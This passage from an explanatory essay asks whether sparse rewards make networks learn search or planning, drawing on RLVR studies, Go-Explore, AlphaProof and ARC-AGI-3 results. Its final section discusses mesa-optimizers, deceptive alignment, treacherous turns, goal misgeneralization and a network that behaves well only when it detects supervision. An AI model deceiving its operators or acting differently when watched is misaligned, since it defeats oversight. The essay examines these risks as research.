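Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, pointed out that if a model solves a problem even once in eight attempts, its pass@256 on that problem is already near the maximum. More training on the problem can barely raise pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised pass@1 only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. When they trained only on problems that the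 model failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the original model's on difficult benchmarks.

They also found that, during ordinary training, the model solved some problems that the original model had failed 256 times. This is weaker evidence of a new ability than it seems, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average will fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. So the original model may already have been able to solve some of these problems, but only rarely.

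The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) found that reinforcement learning improved both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretrained model. The pattern Yue and colleagues described appeared when the model had first trained on correct solutions to the same questions.

### A few decisions, and new combinations

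Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured which changes in a model's text account for its higher accuracy after reinforcement learning. They ran a 4-billion-weight model alongside a version trained by reinforcement learning. The original model generated most of the text, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token. The table gives pass@1 on 120 AIME problems.

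| Change to the original model's text | Pass@1 |
|---|---|
| None | 10.00% |
| Begins with the trained model's usual first word, "Alright" | 13.23% |
| Same first word, and its own most likely token wherever the models disagree | 14.74% |
| The trained model's token wherever the models disagree | 18.44% |
| The trained model writes everything | 19.32% |

When the original model took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model, it recovered 90.5% of the improvement. These few tokens had large effects because the original model had to continue from each of them, and its answers became nearly twice as long. Inserting words such as "wait" according to fixed rules did not reproduce the benefit. The trained model therefore seems to have learned where to change direction, or what to try next, and not just to sound reflective.

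The mixed text also solved 67.5% of the problems within 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. The original model could evidently do most of the detailed work once it had help with a few decisions. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) gives some further support to the amplification view. It found that the training changed which outputs a model was likely to produce, but not how the model internally represents arithmetic errors.

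But better decisions about what to try are an important part of search. If a model learns new ways to combine steps it could already perform, it would be misleading to say that it learned nothing new. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied this with Countdown, a puzzle like the one above. After reinforcement learning, models could solve puzzles with more numbers than in training and find expressions with unfamiliar structures. They learned expressions that divide into two similar halves earlier than they learned long chains of dependent operations. They also had lasting trouble with expressions whose complicated part comes on the right, perhaps because a model writing from left to right has to commit to the beginning before it has worked out the rest.

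*Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that solving the second required the answer to the first. Training on these pairs raised a 4-billion-weight model's accuracy on chains of three problems to 69.4%, compared with 40.3% for ordinary reinforcement learning. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that simulate moving objects. The models' success rate rose from almost zero to 60–70% on new combinations of familiar features, but stayed near zero on new kinds of motion.

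This training seems to need some existing ability to build on, as one would expect with a sparse reward. *Can GRPO Help LLMs Transcend Their Pretraining Origin?* (2025) tested this with two simple operations on data. A model whose pretraining had included only the separate operations scored 0% on tasks that combined them, and reinforcement learning did not help. If pretraining had included even a few combined examples, reinforcement learning could amplify the ability to combine them.

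As of late 2026, published experiments support a view between the two original positions. Outcome rewards mostly strengthen reasoning that pretraining has made possible, but they can also teach a model to combine familiar steps into solutions it would otherwise almost never find. Most of the controlled experiments used models with at most 32 billion weights, so they may be weak evidence about the largest systems. They also rarely measure search directly, and a higher score could come from better first guesses or from better exploration.

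Training can make a model less useful to an external search, such as a program that generates many answers and checks them. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that a trained model may stop producing rare correct solutions that such a program could have found. Its evidence comes from one family of models and two mathematics benchmarks.

### Internal and external search in board games

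Schultz and colleagues gave the same kind of model both sorts of search, which allows a more direct comparison. Their chess model had 2.7 billion weights and reached an estimated rating of 2,923 without search. With external tree search, it reached 2,988 after 100 simulations per move, 3,131 after 500 and 3,209 after 2,000. Schultz and colleagues caution that these ratings are estimates on a scale for fast games, which the versions with search would have been too slow to play.

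For internal search, they continued the model's training on a mixture in which 40% of the data was written-out search trees. The instructions specified how many moves to consider at each position and how far ahead to look. In a test of 5,980 positions, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6% of the time. In one position it initially gave the wrong move the highest value, then wrote out the consequences of the three moves it had rated highest and switched to the only winning one. The model played better when it could write larger trees.

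The model learned this procedure by imitation, so the experiment shows that a language model can learn to search, but doesn't show that a sparse reward would lead it to do so. By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Zero's rewards did encourage search-like text, but nobody specified a procedure, so it is harder to tell how systematic the search is.

### AlphaProof and reasoning in plain text

Mathematical proof suits external search because a computer can check every step. AlphaProof, a system from Google DeepMind, writes proofs in Lean, a programming language that accepts only valid steps. The reward is sparse because an incomplete proof receives no reward. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) describes how AlphaProof combines a language model with a version of AlphaZero's tree search. Each node is a state of the proof, which lists what remains to be shown, and each branch is a possible next step. Some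 steps split the proof into several parts, so the search uses special nodes that require a proof of every part. For example, a proof by induction must prove the first case and show that each case implies the next.

As in AlphaZero, the number of visits to each step gives the network a better policy to learn from. Lean also removes two of the problems that DeepSeek-AI had with tree search over ordinary text, because it defines what counts as a step and calculates the exact state that follows. AlphaProof and a geometry system together reached silver-medal level on the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026).

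Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced gold-medal scores on the 2025 Olympiad with language models that reasoned and wrote their proofs in ordinary language. These models needed neither Lean nor a tree of proof states. Google DeepMind described its system as exploring several solutions in parallel, which suggests that its search did not all take place in one chain of thought. The problems, the underlying models and the amount of computation also differed from 2024, so the higher scores are not a clean comparison of the two methods.

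External search has remained useful alongside plain-text reasoning. Aristotle, another system that reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems, proposes intermediate results through informal reasoning and then uses a search algorithm to complete the proofs in Lean (*Aristotle*, 2025). The informal reasoning can suggest a promising route, and the search can work out the details because Lean checks whether each step is valid. Better reasoning in text therefore leaves less for a hand-written search to do, but doesn't necessarily make it obsolete.

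### Exploring with longer actions

Outcome-reward training explores by varying individual tokens, which works only if such variations sometimes lead to success. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) studied tasks where this fails. An agent had to visit coloured locations in a particular order while avoiding walls, and got a single reward for completing the whole sequence. In one version, the agent was a simulated four-legged robot that had to control each joint.

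The researchers first trained a sequence model, similar in design to a language model, to predict the actions of skilled agents. The recordings did not label the agents' goals, but the model came to represent them in its activations. A small change to the activations *e* in the middle of the network,

*e* ← *e* + *Ue*,

could make the model head for a chosen location, where *U* is a matrix of learned numbers for that goal. Applying several such changes in the right order solved new tasks that were longer than those in the recordings.

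A second network, the metacontroller, then learned to produce these changes without goal labels. It represents each behaviour as a short list of numbers, *z*, and updates it by

*z*ₜ = *β*ₜ*z̃*ₜ + (1 − *β*ₜ)*z*ₜ₋₁

Here *z̃*ₜ is a proposed new behaviour and *β*ₜ is a switch with a value between 0 and 1. The current behaviour continues while the switch is near 0, and a new one starts when it is near 1. After training, the switch moved almost exactly when the recorded agent changed its goal. One value of *z* might therefore represent something like "go to the blue location" and last for many individual movements.

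This makes the space to explore much smaller. For example, a task with 100 moves, each in one of four directions, has about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰ sequences of moves. If the same task is treated as five visits, each to one of eight locations, there are only 32,768 sequences.

In the last stage, reinforcement learning trains a new policy to choose the values of *z*, and the frozen sequence model turns each choice into movements. Kobayashi and colleagues compared this with applying GRPO to the sequence model's individual actions. Random variation in those actions produced a success about once in a million attempts, and GRPO failed to learn the tasks within a million episodes. Reinforcement learning over *z* achieved a high success rate.

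The new policy and the algorithm that trains it do the exploring. The policy tries different combinations of behaviours, and gradient descent makes the successful ones more likely. The method shows that learned, longer actions can solve a discovery problem that ordinary exploration cannot. It is not evidence that sparse rewards forced the network to plan, because the policy does not have to compare several plans before acting. The method resembles the later version of Go-Explore in which a network pursued intermediate goals, except that here the sequence model and metacontroller learned suitable goals from recordings. Kobayashi and colleagues tested it only in simple simulated worlds and left its use in large language models to future work.

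### Does search across many tokens count as learned search?

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge distinguished mesa-optimizers that work within one forward pass from those that work across several. A search within one pass, like the look-ahead in Leela's chess network, must fit in a fixed number of layers, which Millidge thought would make powerful search difficult. A search across passes can use tokens as memory, because each pass can read the tokens that earlier passes produced. Millidge described step-by-step reasoning in language models as a very basic form of direct optimization.

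Longer answers also weaken Ivan Vendrov's argument that a fixed computing budget favours heuristics over search. DeepSeek-R1's answers to a set of competition problems from 2024 averaged 8,793 tokens. If one pass allows 50 steps in sequence, as in Vendrov's illustration, an answer of that length allows about 440,000. The model can use more computation on a harder problem, so it doesn't have to choose between a good first guess and a search.

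Search in a chain of thought counts as learned search because the network's weights determine which approaches to propose, how to evaluate them and when to go back. The program that runs the network once per token is hand-written, but it only picks tokens from the network's probabilities and returns them as input. A tree search or a vote among many answers is external search, because hand-written code selects which options to explore or keep. A system that combines the two kinds has learned search inside an external search.

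Backtracking is learned whether it came from pretraining or reinforcement learning, because gradient descent sets the weights in both. The dispute about amplification therefore doesn't affect this classification, but it does matter for the claim that sparse rewards lead to learned search, because a model that learned to backtrack by predicting people's writing didn't need a sparse reward to do so.

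A written search may also differ from the computation that produces the answer. The answer might be determined before the model writes out several alternatives, which then have no effect on it. Millidge also raised the opposite possibility, that a model could encode hidden information in its choice of words for later passes to use. Reading the text is therefore not enough to establish what the model is searching over.

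It is also unclear whether such a model has the explicitly represented objective that Hubinger and colleagues require of a mesa-optimizer. In the number puzzle, the model states the target of 43 in its chain of thought and compares each attempt with it. But this objective comes from the user and changes with the next problem. Whatever leads the model to adopt the user's target is in its weights, and the chain of thought may not reveal it.

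## Do successes with external search refute the argument or only postpone it?

According to the argument from sparse rewards, a network that regularly earns a distant reward must have learned to plan. Go-Explore's networks beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge, but hand-written code had already found the routes they trained on. We could take this as a counterexample, or we could say that the code only did the planning earlier and that networks will have to learn to plan once nobody can run such code for them.

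### The case for each position

The case for refutation is mostly logical. If sparse rewards force a network to plan, no network should succeed at a sparse-reward task without planning. Go-Explore shows that something other than the network can find the reward, and that a network can learn to reach it afterwards. Nobody has checked whether those networks plan anyway, but nothing in their training obviously required them to. The agent that explored the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a table is a clearer case because it had no network.

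Losing the simulator at deployment does not necessarily change this. Ecoffet and colleagues note that engineers usually train robot policies in simulation before moving them to real robots, and expect simulators to remain in use for the foreseeable future. If the real task is close enough to the simulated one, nobody has to repeat the search after deployment.

The case for postponement starts with the resources the search used. Go-Explore typically played 2 billion frames of a game, and it could restore saved states and lose any number of lives without penalty. A robot in an unfamiliar kitchen can't search this way, because it has only one kitchen, it can't undo a dropped glass, and its owner won't wait while it tries a million ways to open a cupboard.

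Hubinger and colleagues supply a premise for this position when they hypothesize that reaching a given level of performance in an environment always takes some minimum amount of optimization, whether the training process or the trained network applies it. If so, when training could not cover the new kitchen and no search program runs beside the network, the network has to do the remaining optimization itself. They add that a network that searches can respond to a new situation immediately, whereas the training process can only correct the policy afterwards.

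### Each side is right about a different claim

The refutation holds for discovery. Go-Explore's agent could find the reward only after a search, but the network didn't have to do the searching.

The postponement position is at least partly right about adaptation. A stored route is no use in a maze with different walls, so someone or something has to work out a new one. But, as with the floor plans in the corridor, this need doesn't depend on how rare the reward is. Proponents of the position can therefore still predict that networks will learn to plan, but they can't use rare rewards to explain why.

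Neither side gains much from the execution claim, because a controller can carry out a long sequence without comparing options.

The word "postpone" is also too strong for some tasks. The rooms in Montezuma's Revenge never change, so a network that has learned them has no planning left to do. Even varied tasks may require little planning. In the MuZero experiments, the Minipacman agent faced a new maze in every episode but performed only slightly worse when it acted without tree search.

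### When does it pay to replace search with a network?

Suppose a search takes *s* seconds of computing per decision, and a network that replaces it takes *a* seconds per decision after a training cost of *C* seconds. Making *n* decisions costs *sn* with the search and *C* + *an* with the network. The two are equal when *C* + *an* = *sn*, so the network pays for itself after

*n* = *C* / (*s* − *a*)

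decisions. With *C* = 1,000,000 seconds (about 12 days on one machine), *s* = 10 and *a* = 0.01, this is 1,000,000 / 9.99, or about 100,100 decisions.

A million seconds is also enough time for 100,000 searches of 10 seconds each. So if nearly all the training time was spent searching positions to produce training data, the network has to make about as many decisions as there were positions in that data before it saves time overall. A warehouse robot that makes one decision a second would reach that number in 28 hours. A factory that plans its production once a day would need 274 years, so it should keep using search.

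The calculation assumes that the network's decisions are as good as the search's. If each one is worse, and avoiding that loss is worth 5 seconds of computing, the denominator falls to 4.99 and the break-even point rises to about 200,400 decisions.

The formula also assumes that the network stays useful. Suppose the task changes so much after every 10,000 decisions that the network needs complete retraining. Each period then takes 1,000,100 seconds with the network and only 100,000 with the search, although the network decides a thousand times faster. A network that could adapt to the changes by itself would avoid the retraining. Saving that time is a reason to want such networks, but the formula doesn't show how they would adapt.

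### Cheap decisions do not favour learned search

A search inside a network also takes time, so when engineers remove a search program to save time, the network doesn't necessarily have to take over its work. Suppose a reactive network needs 0.01 seconds per decision, while a network that compares options needs one second. The second network would still save enough time to make up for its training after about 111,000 decisions. But if both perform equally well, the reactive network is a hundred times faster, and if a robot has to act within a tenth of a second, only the reactive network can be used.

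Hubinger and colleagues make a similar point about training. Penalizing slow networks favors those that use heuristics worked out during training over those that do their own optimization, so it should make mesa-optimizers less likely. They also speculate that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can't be a mesa-optimizer.

So the need for speed, a common reason to drop external search, also counts against learned search. A difference in quality can favour learned search. If the reactive network fails in 30% of new mazes and the searching one in 5%, an extra second per decision may be well worth it.

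### Four outcomes at deployment

| Outcome | Conditions that favour it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive policy | Situations repeat or share shortcuts, and decisions must be fast | Probably Go-Explore's Atari networks |
| Learned search | Instances are new and have few shortcuts, the network has time to compare options, and training can reach a search procedure | The Sokoban network |
| External search stays | The rules or a good simulator are available in use, and better decisions are worth the wait | Chess engines |
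| Training continues | The new instance provides examples or feedback, and early mistakes are affordable | Test-time training |

In *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, Beren Millidge expects advanced AI to be mostly amortized with some direct optimization, partly because people seem to work this way. People rely on practised responses when a task is familiar or when they are tired or distracted, but they can plan when a task is new and they have the energy. Existing hybrids such as AlphaZero are less flexible because their designers decide in advance how to divide the work between the network and the search.

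Millidge also gives a reason why external search can be hard to keep. Planning has been very effective in narrow, known domains such as board games, but it has worked poorly when there are very many possible actions, outcomes are partly random, or the agent sees only part of its situation. Much of the real world is like this, which supports the postponement position's claim that external search will often be unavailable. But the same features also make planning difficult for a network.

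### Training a network to imitate learning

Algorithm distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains a network to learn by trial and error. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many related tasks and recorded its whole learning history on each, from clumsy first attempts to skilled later ones. They trained a transformer to predict the next action from a stretch of this history covering several episodes. To predict well, the transformer had to capture how behaviour improves from one episode to the next.

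In one set of tasks, the agent had to find an invisible goal square in a dark room. In a new room, the transformer explored, found the goal and did better in later episodes, even though its weights were frozen. It could learn a new task in fewer episodes than the algorithm it had imitated. A transformer trained only on expert episodes did not improve in the same way, presumably because the experts had already finished exploring.

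This is a very direct example of postponement. Gradient descent did the original exploring, and the transformer took over when gradient descent stopped. But the transformer explored by walking around the room, so it didn't need to compare routes internally. Demski's term mesa-learning fits this better than learned search. A sparse reward didn't push the transformer to learn to explore either, because it received a training signal for every action it predicted.

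Search results can also be used to train a model for further search. SOAR, a system that fine-tunes a language model on traces of its own search, solved up to 52% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026). In each puzzle, a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule, and the solver applies the rule to another grid.

### Continuing to train

Engineers can also use gradient descent after the main training ends. In test-time training, it temporarily changes the model's weights for the problem at hand. Ekin Akyürek and colleagues applied this to ARC-AGI-1 in a 2025 paper. For each puzzle, they held back one of the example pairs as a practice question, created more with transformations such as rotating the grids, and briefly trained the model on them before it answered. A model with 8 billion weights solved 53% of the public validation puzzles, and the extra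 training made models up to six times as accurate.

In early 2026, Mert Yuksekgonul and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to a language model while it worked on a single open problem. Their method, TTT-Discover, is designed to find one excellent solution, so it doesn't matter if most attempts are poor.

Test-time training weakens the view that external search only postpones the argument, because the base optimizer can keep searching after deployment and the network may never have to learn to search. But test-time training needs something to learn from, such as the examples that come with a puzzle or the measured speed of a program. A robot crossing a road gets useful feedback only after it has made its decision.

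### When nobody needs the network afterwards

Sometimes people only want the solution that a search finds. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to a program. Automatic tests score each new version, and an evolutionary algorithm keeps promising versions as starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best was 49, using a method from 1969.

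Once the procedure exists, any computer can run it without AlphaEvolve. There is no network to train on the results, so *C* is zero and the break-even formula does not apply. The language models contributed good guesses without having to learn anything from the external search. For one-off discoveries like this, success with external search neither requires nor postpones learned planning.

AlphaEvolve also found a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing resources. A scheduler makes decisions all the time, so in this case the search was amortized over many later decisions. But the search produced a short program, so amortization does not always need a neural network, let alone one that plans.

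### ARC-AGI-3 takes away most of the help

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026, comes close to the conditions that the postponement position describes. It consists of small games on a 64×64 grid, with no instructions and no stated goal. Later levels of a game combine its rules into harder puzzles. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for official evaluations and 55 private ones for competitions.

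The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If people need *h* actions for a level and the agent needs *a*, the level's score is basically

(*h* / *a*)²

The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the example of a level that takes a person 10 actions and an AI system 100, so the system scores 1%. Later levels count for more. Restarting doesn't help much, because a reset counts as an action and only returns the agent to the start of the current level, as *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains.

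We can apply this rule to the 20-junction corridor. Suppose a floor plan on the screen shows the way, so a person needs 20 actions. The simple program that only records where each attempt ended might make every possible mistake once. It would use 210 actions on failed attempts, 20 on resets and 20 on the successful attempt, for a total of 250 and a score of 0.64%. Go-Explore, which used billions of frames, would score practically nothing.

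But ARC-AGI-3 counts only actions in the game. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* points out that reasoning between actions is not counted. In Wentworth's terms, the benchmark penalises search in the territory and does not limit search in the map. This favours systems that plan, regardless of which component does the planning.

ARC Prize found that random search could beat some of the games in a 2025 preview without any reasoning, and it intended to make later games more resistant to this kind of search.

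### The scores rose from under 1% to 100%

All the leading models that ARC Prize tested at launch scored below 1%. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%. ARC Prize's *Results*, which goes up to 20 November 2026, lists 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

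These scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses. The standard one lets the model pass on only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between actions and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3% with the standard harness and that Fable 5.2 leads on that harness with 81.2%.

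GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same effect. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that its score rose from 7.8% to 38.3% when it could keep its reasoning and summarize old context. Both additions improve the model's memory, so it doesn't have to work out the rules of a game again after every move, but neither adds search.

With the Provider Adapter and the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people even when they could finish a game. Instead, once these models understood a game's rules, they generally played about as efficiently as people.

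The models did this without a simulator, free resets or a hand-written search for routes, so a trained network can succeed without those aids, as the postponement position predicts. It is harder to tell whether the network succeeds by searching. GPT-6 Astra's notes contained rules, the positions of objects and ordered plans, such as which mechanism to extend first and which to shorten afterwards. A written plan shows that the model thought ahead, but not whether it compared that plan with others.

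The results for different reasoning settings add to the doubt. With the Provider Adapter, GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning effort set to "none". The model apparently doesn't need to write out a long search before every move, although it might still look ahead within its forward passes or in its notes.

Part of the improvement may also come from familiarity. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* notes that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but did worse than the older model in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. We would expect this if training had amortized some of the work of discovering rules. *Transforming Integer Grids to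 Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, governs performance on ARC-AGI-3.

### Some models write their own search programs

A hand-written harness can fail badly on an unfamiliar game. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on the game its harness was designed around and 0% on an unfamiliar one with the same harness. The people who wrote the harness had done some of the adapting, which they could only do for a game they knew.

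More general harnesses leave this job to the model. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what had happened, and use it to plan. The models' weights did not change. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, including second attempts at games where it first scored below 80%. Without the harness it scored 13.33%.

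ARC Prize also tested GPT-6 Astra in a harness that let it run code. For a game set in a maze with guards, the model wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and another to compare its predictions with the actual game. It wrote other search algorithms and planners for other games.

Such a program doesn't fit neatly into any of the four places for search. It runs outside the network, like AlphaZero's tree search, but no engineer wrote it. It isn't strictly learned search, because the network's weights don't carry out the comparisons. Still, the model identified the need for a search, described the rules and the goal, and used the result. This may matter more to the postponement position than where the comparisons run, because the network can now set up a search for an unfamiliar task.

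Smaller open systems suggest that engineers' additions are not always useful. ARC Prize (2026) awarded its first milestone prizes to competition entries that had to run without outside models. The winning entry, from Tufa Labs, had a small language model write and run Python, and the team found that hand-crafted tools made the system perform worse. The second- and third-placed entries had a model look at the screen and choose actions directly. The third also included code to generate several candidate actions and pick the best, but this was switched off in its highest-scoring run. Faisal reports that by December, Tufa Labs had won the whole ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%.

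None of this shows that sparse rewards produced the ability. The developers of the leading models have not published enough about their training for others to tell how much of the ability came from people's writing, from frequent feedback on similar games, or from single rewards at the end of long tasks.

### What would count against each position?

The refutation would be in doubt if networks repeatedly learned to plan where planning seemed unnecessary. Suppose researchers trained many networks on Go-Explore's routes through an unchanging game and found that they all compared routes internally and played badly when this comparison was disrupted. The networks would have learned to plan even though external search had already found the routes and no new instance required them to adapt. If this happened more often with a single final reward than with frequent rewards for the same routes, the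 sparse reward would be the likely cause.

Evidence against the view that these successes only postpone the argument would have to come from tasks with new instances and few shortcuts. An example would be a network that masters such a task without using external search, writing its own code or being trained further, if inspection shows that it doesn't compare options at all. Success by a reactive network in ordinary chess would be weaker evidence, because chess has many patterns to exploit.

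The prediction that networks will eventually have to learn to plan also fails if they never lose outside help. If companies find it cheaper to keep search programs and training running wherever planning is useful, networks may never have to learn it. Anyone who makes this prediction should specify in advance which tasks it covers and which kinds of help must be absent. Otherwise they can dismiss every success by a network that doesn't plan by saying that the task wasn't varied enough.

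## Why does it matter for safety which one does the searching?

Engineers who write a search program can write down what counts as success, or at least read it in the code. But nobody writes the mesa-objective of a learned search, and it may differ from the base objective.

### Red doors and blue doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent in a maze. The base objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors in training are red, so an agent whose own objective gave 1 for reaching anything red would earn the same rewards in training.

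Now suppose the doors at deployment are blue and the mazes contain red objects that aren't doors. An agent that learned to look for doors still goes to the door, and Hubinger and colleagues call it robustly aligned. An agent that learned to look for red things goes to the red objects. They call this agent pseudo-aligned, because its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not elsewhere. A third agent might be unable to navigate the new mazes at all. The pseudo-aligned agent is the most worrying of the three because it can still navigate and uses this skill to reach the wrong place.

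Learned search could make the problem worse, because a mesa-optimizer is likely to keep pursuing its own objective in unfamiliar situations. It might also take extreme actions that nobody saw in training. The worst case Hubinger and colleagues describe is deceptive alignment, in which a capable mesa-optimizer with the wrong objective learns to behave as if it had the right one. However, they only assume that search leads to coherent objectives, and they say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for them.

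An objective that people can read may still be a bad one. If the programmers write down the wrong goal, an external search will optimize for it. Hubinger and colleagues call this the outer alignment problem, and they call the gap between the base objective and the mesa-objective the inner alignment problem. Replacing learned search with external search could help only with the inner alignment problem.

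### The agent that went right

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) produced something very similar in real networks. One of the networks played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. The agent starts on the left, has to get past enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only when it reaches a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, where an agent remains capable in a new environment but appears to pursue a different reward.

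*CoinRun* (2023) suggests that the coin mattered little. An agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

In another experiment, an agent earned a reward for opening chests, each of which required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to pursue keys partly because they were a less sparse goal than chests. Sparse rewards might therefore affect what a network learns to pursue, whether or not they make it plan.

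In CoinRun, varying the training by placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. But engineers have to know what to vary. In the red-door maze, they would have to think of painting a few doors blue.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem without requiring the model to represent a goal internally. In one example, an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order had learned to follow an expert partner. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that used the wrong order, the agent kept following it, even though it could observe the repeated penalties, and scored worse than it would have by standing still.

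Their definition also covers language models. They gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion weights, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for the values of two unknown variables and then evaluates an expression. When they then gave it 6 + 2 to evaluate, it output "What's 6?" A goal of asking at least one question before answering would explain this behaviour, but copying the pattern in the examples would explain it equally well.

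### Do these agents plan?

Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimization. Their formal test of whether an agent is goal-directed uses only the path the agent takes, so it can't detect an internal search. A reactive policy also seems well able to run right and jump over obstacles.

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examines the internals of another network from the same experiments, which had learned to find cheese that was always near the top-right corner of a maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes towards the corner.

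In a layer about halfway through the network, 11 of 128 channels tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with activations from other mazes. At the junction where the routes to the cheese and the corner separate, the most likely action changed in 40% of cases if the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% if it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a large value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, although some places were much harder to reach this way.

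The network therefore represents the location of one of its goals, and people can partly change that goal. But the network might simply head towards that location without working out a route. The straight-line distance from the junction to the cheese helped to predict whether the agent would go there, even after the researchers accounted for the number of steps along the corridors. This seems to fit the simpler explanation better, since the choices of a planner that compared the lengths of routes should depend mainly on the number of steps. The evidence is weak, however, because Mini and colleagues didn't test for planning.

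Such agents showed surprisingly orderly preferences in more recent experiments. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to reach objects of particular colours and shapes in small mazes. Most agents trained on one object and then on another. Brown and Young then offered each agent pairs of objects, many of them unfamiliar, and gave every object a score based on the agent's choices. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of the pairs that weren't used to calculate them. Preferences from the first stage of training often survived the second.

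Hubinger and colleagues linked coherent objectives with search, but Brown and Young's evidence is purely behavioural. A network could have consistent preferences without comparing any plans if some shapes attracted it more strongly than others.

### How dangerous is a wrong goal without search?

In *Selection vs Control*, Demski argues that a powerful controller without internal search could be severely misaligned, though not through an explicitly planned treacherous turn. In a treacherous turn, a system cooperates while it is weak and acts against its operators once it can succeed. Demski adds that nobody understands mesa-optimizers well enough to be confident about this argument.

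Matthew Barnett's *Malign generalization without internal search* gives an example of a model that fails harmfully without doing any search itself. A simulated lunar lander trains with a landing pad that is always red. It learns a few rules, such as firing the right thruster slightly harder than the left when the red area is to the left. If the real pad is blue and a nearby crater is red, the lander steers competently into the crater without comparing any options.

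Hubinger objected that such simple examples may not matter much, because a system probably needs optimization to be capable enough to pose a serious risk. Barnett had suggested that a more capable agent could use similar rules to choose among complicated subroutines, some of which might search for a proof or the fastest route to Paris. Hubinger considered this agent just an optimizer whose objective depends on the situation. Barnett replied that the fault would lie in the rules that choose the subroutine, not in any of the searches. People can describe almost any program as maximizing something, but doing so may not help them find the fault.

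Search probably makes a system more capable in unfamiliar situations, and a wrong goal is more dangerous in a capable system. But the harm also depends on what the system controls. A reactive policy that operates a power station could do a lot of damage even if it isn't very capable.

The second half of Demski's claim is also open to an objection, because a network can produce the results of planning without planning, as the chess networks trained on Stockfish's evaluations may do. Similarly, a network might copy deceptive behaviour from its training data, or learn to behave well only when it detects signs of supervision because this earned more reward. Such a network would still deceive its operators, though it would probably adapt less well than a planner if they did something unexpected.

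### Do amortized systems stay close to their training data?

Beren Millidge gives a different reason for thinking that systems without search are safer. According to *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, a direct optimizer with enough computing power can behave in ways unrelated to its past behaviour. An amortized system repeats and generalizes what worked in training, and extra computing power only helps it match the patterns in its data more closely. If those patterns make dangerous behaviour very unlikely, a better model should be safer, and the main remaining risk is that it generalizes wrongly. Engineers then have to choose both the training data and the reward carefully.

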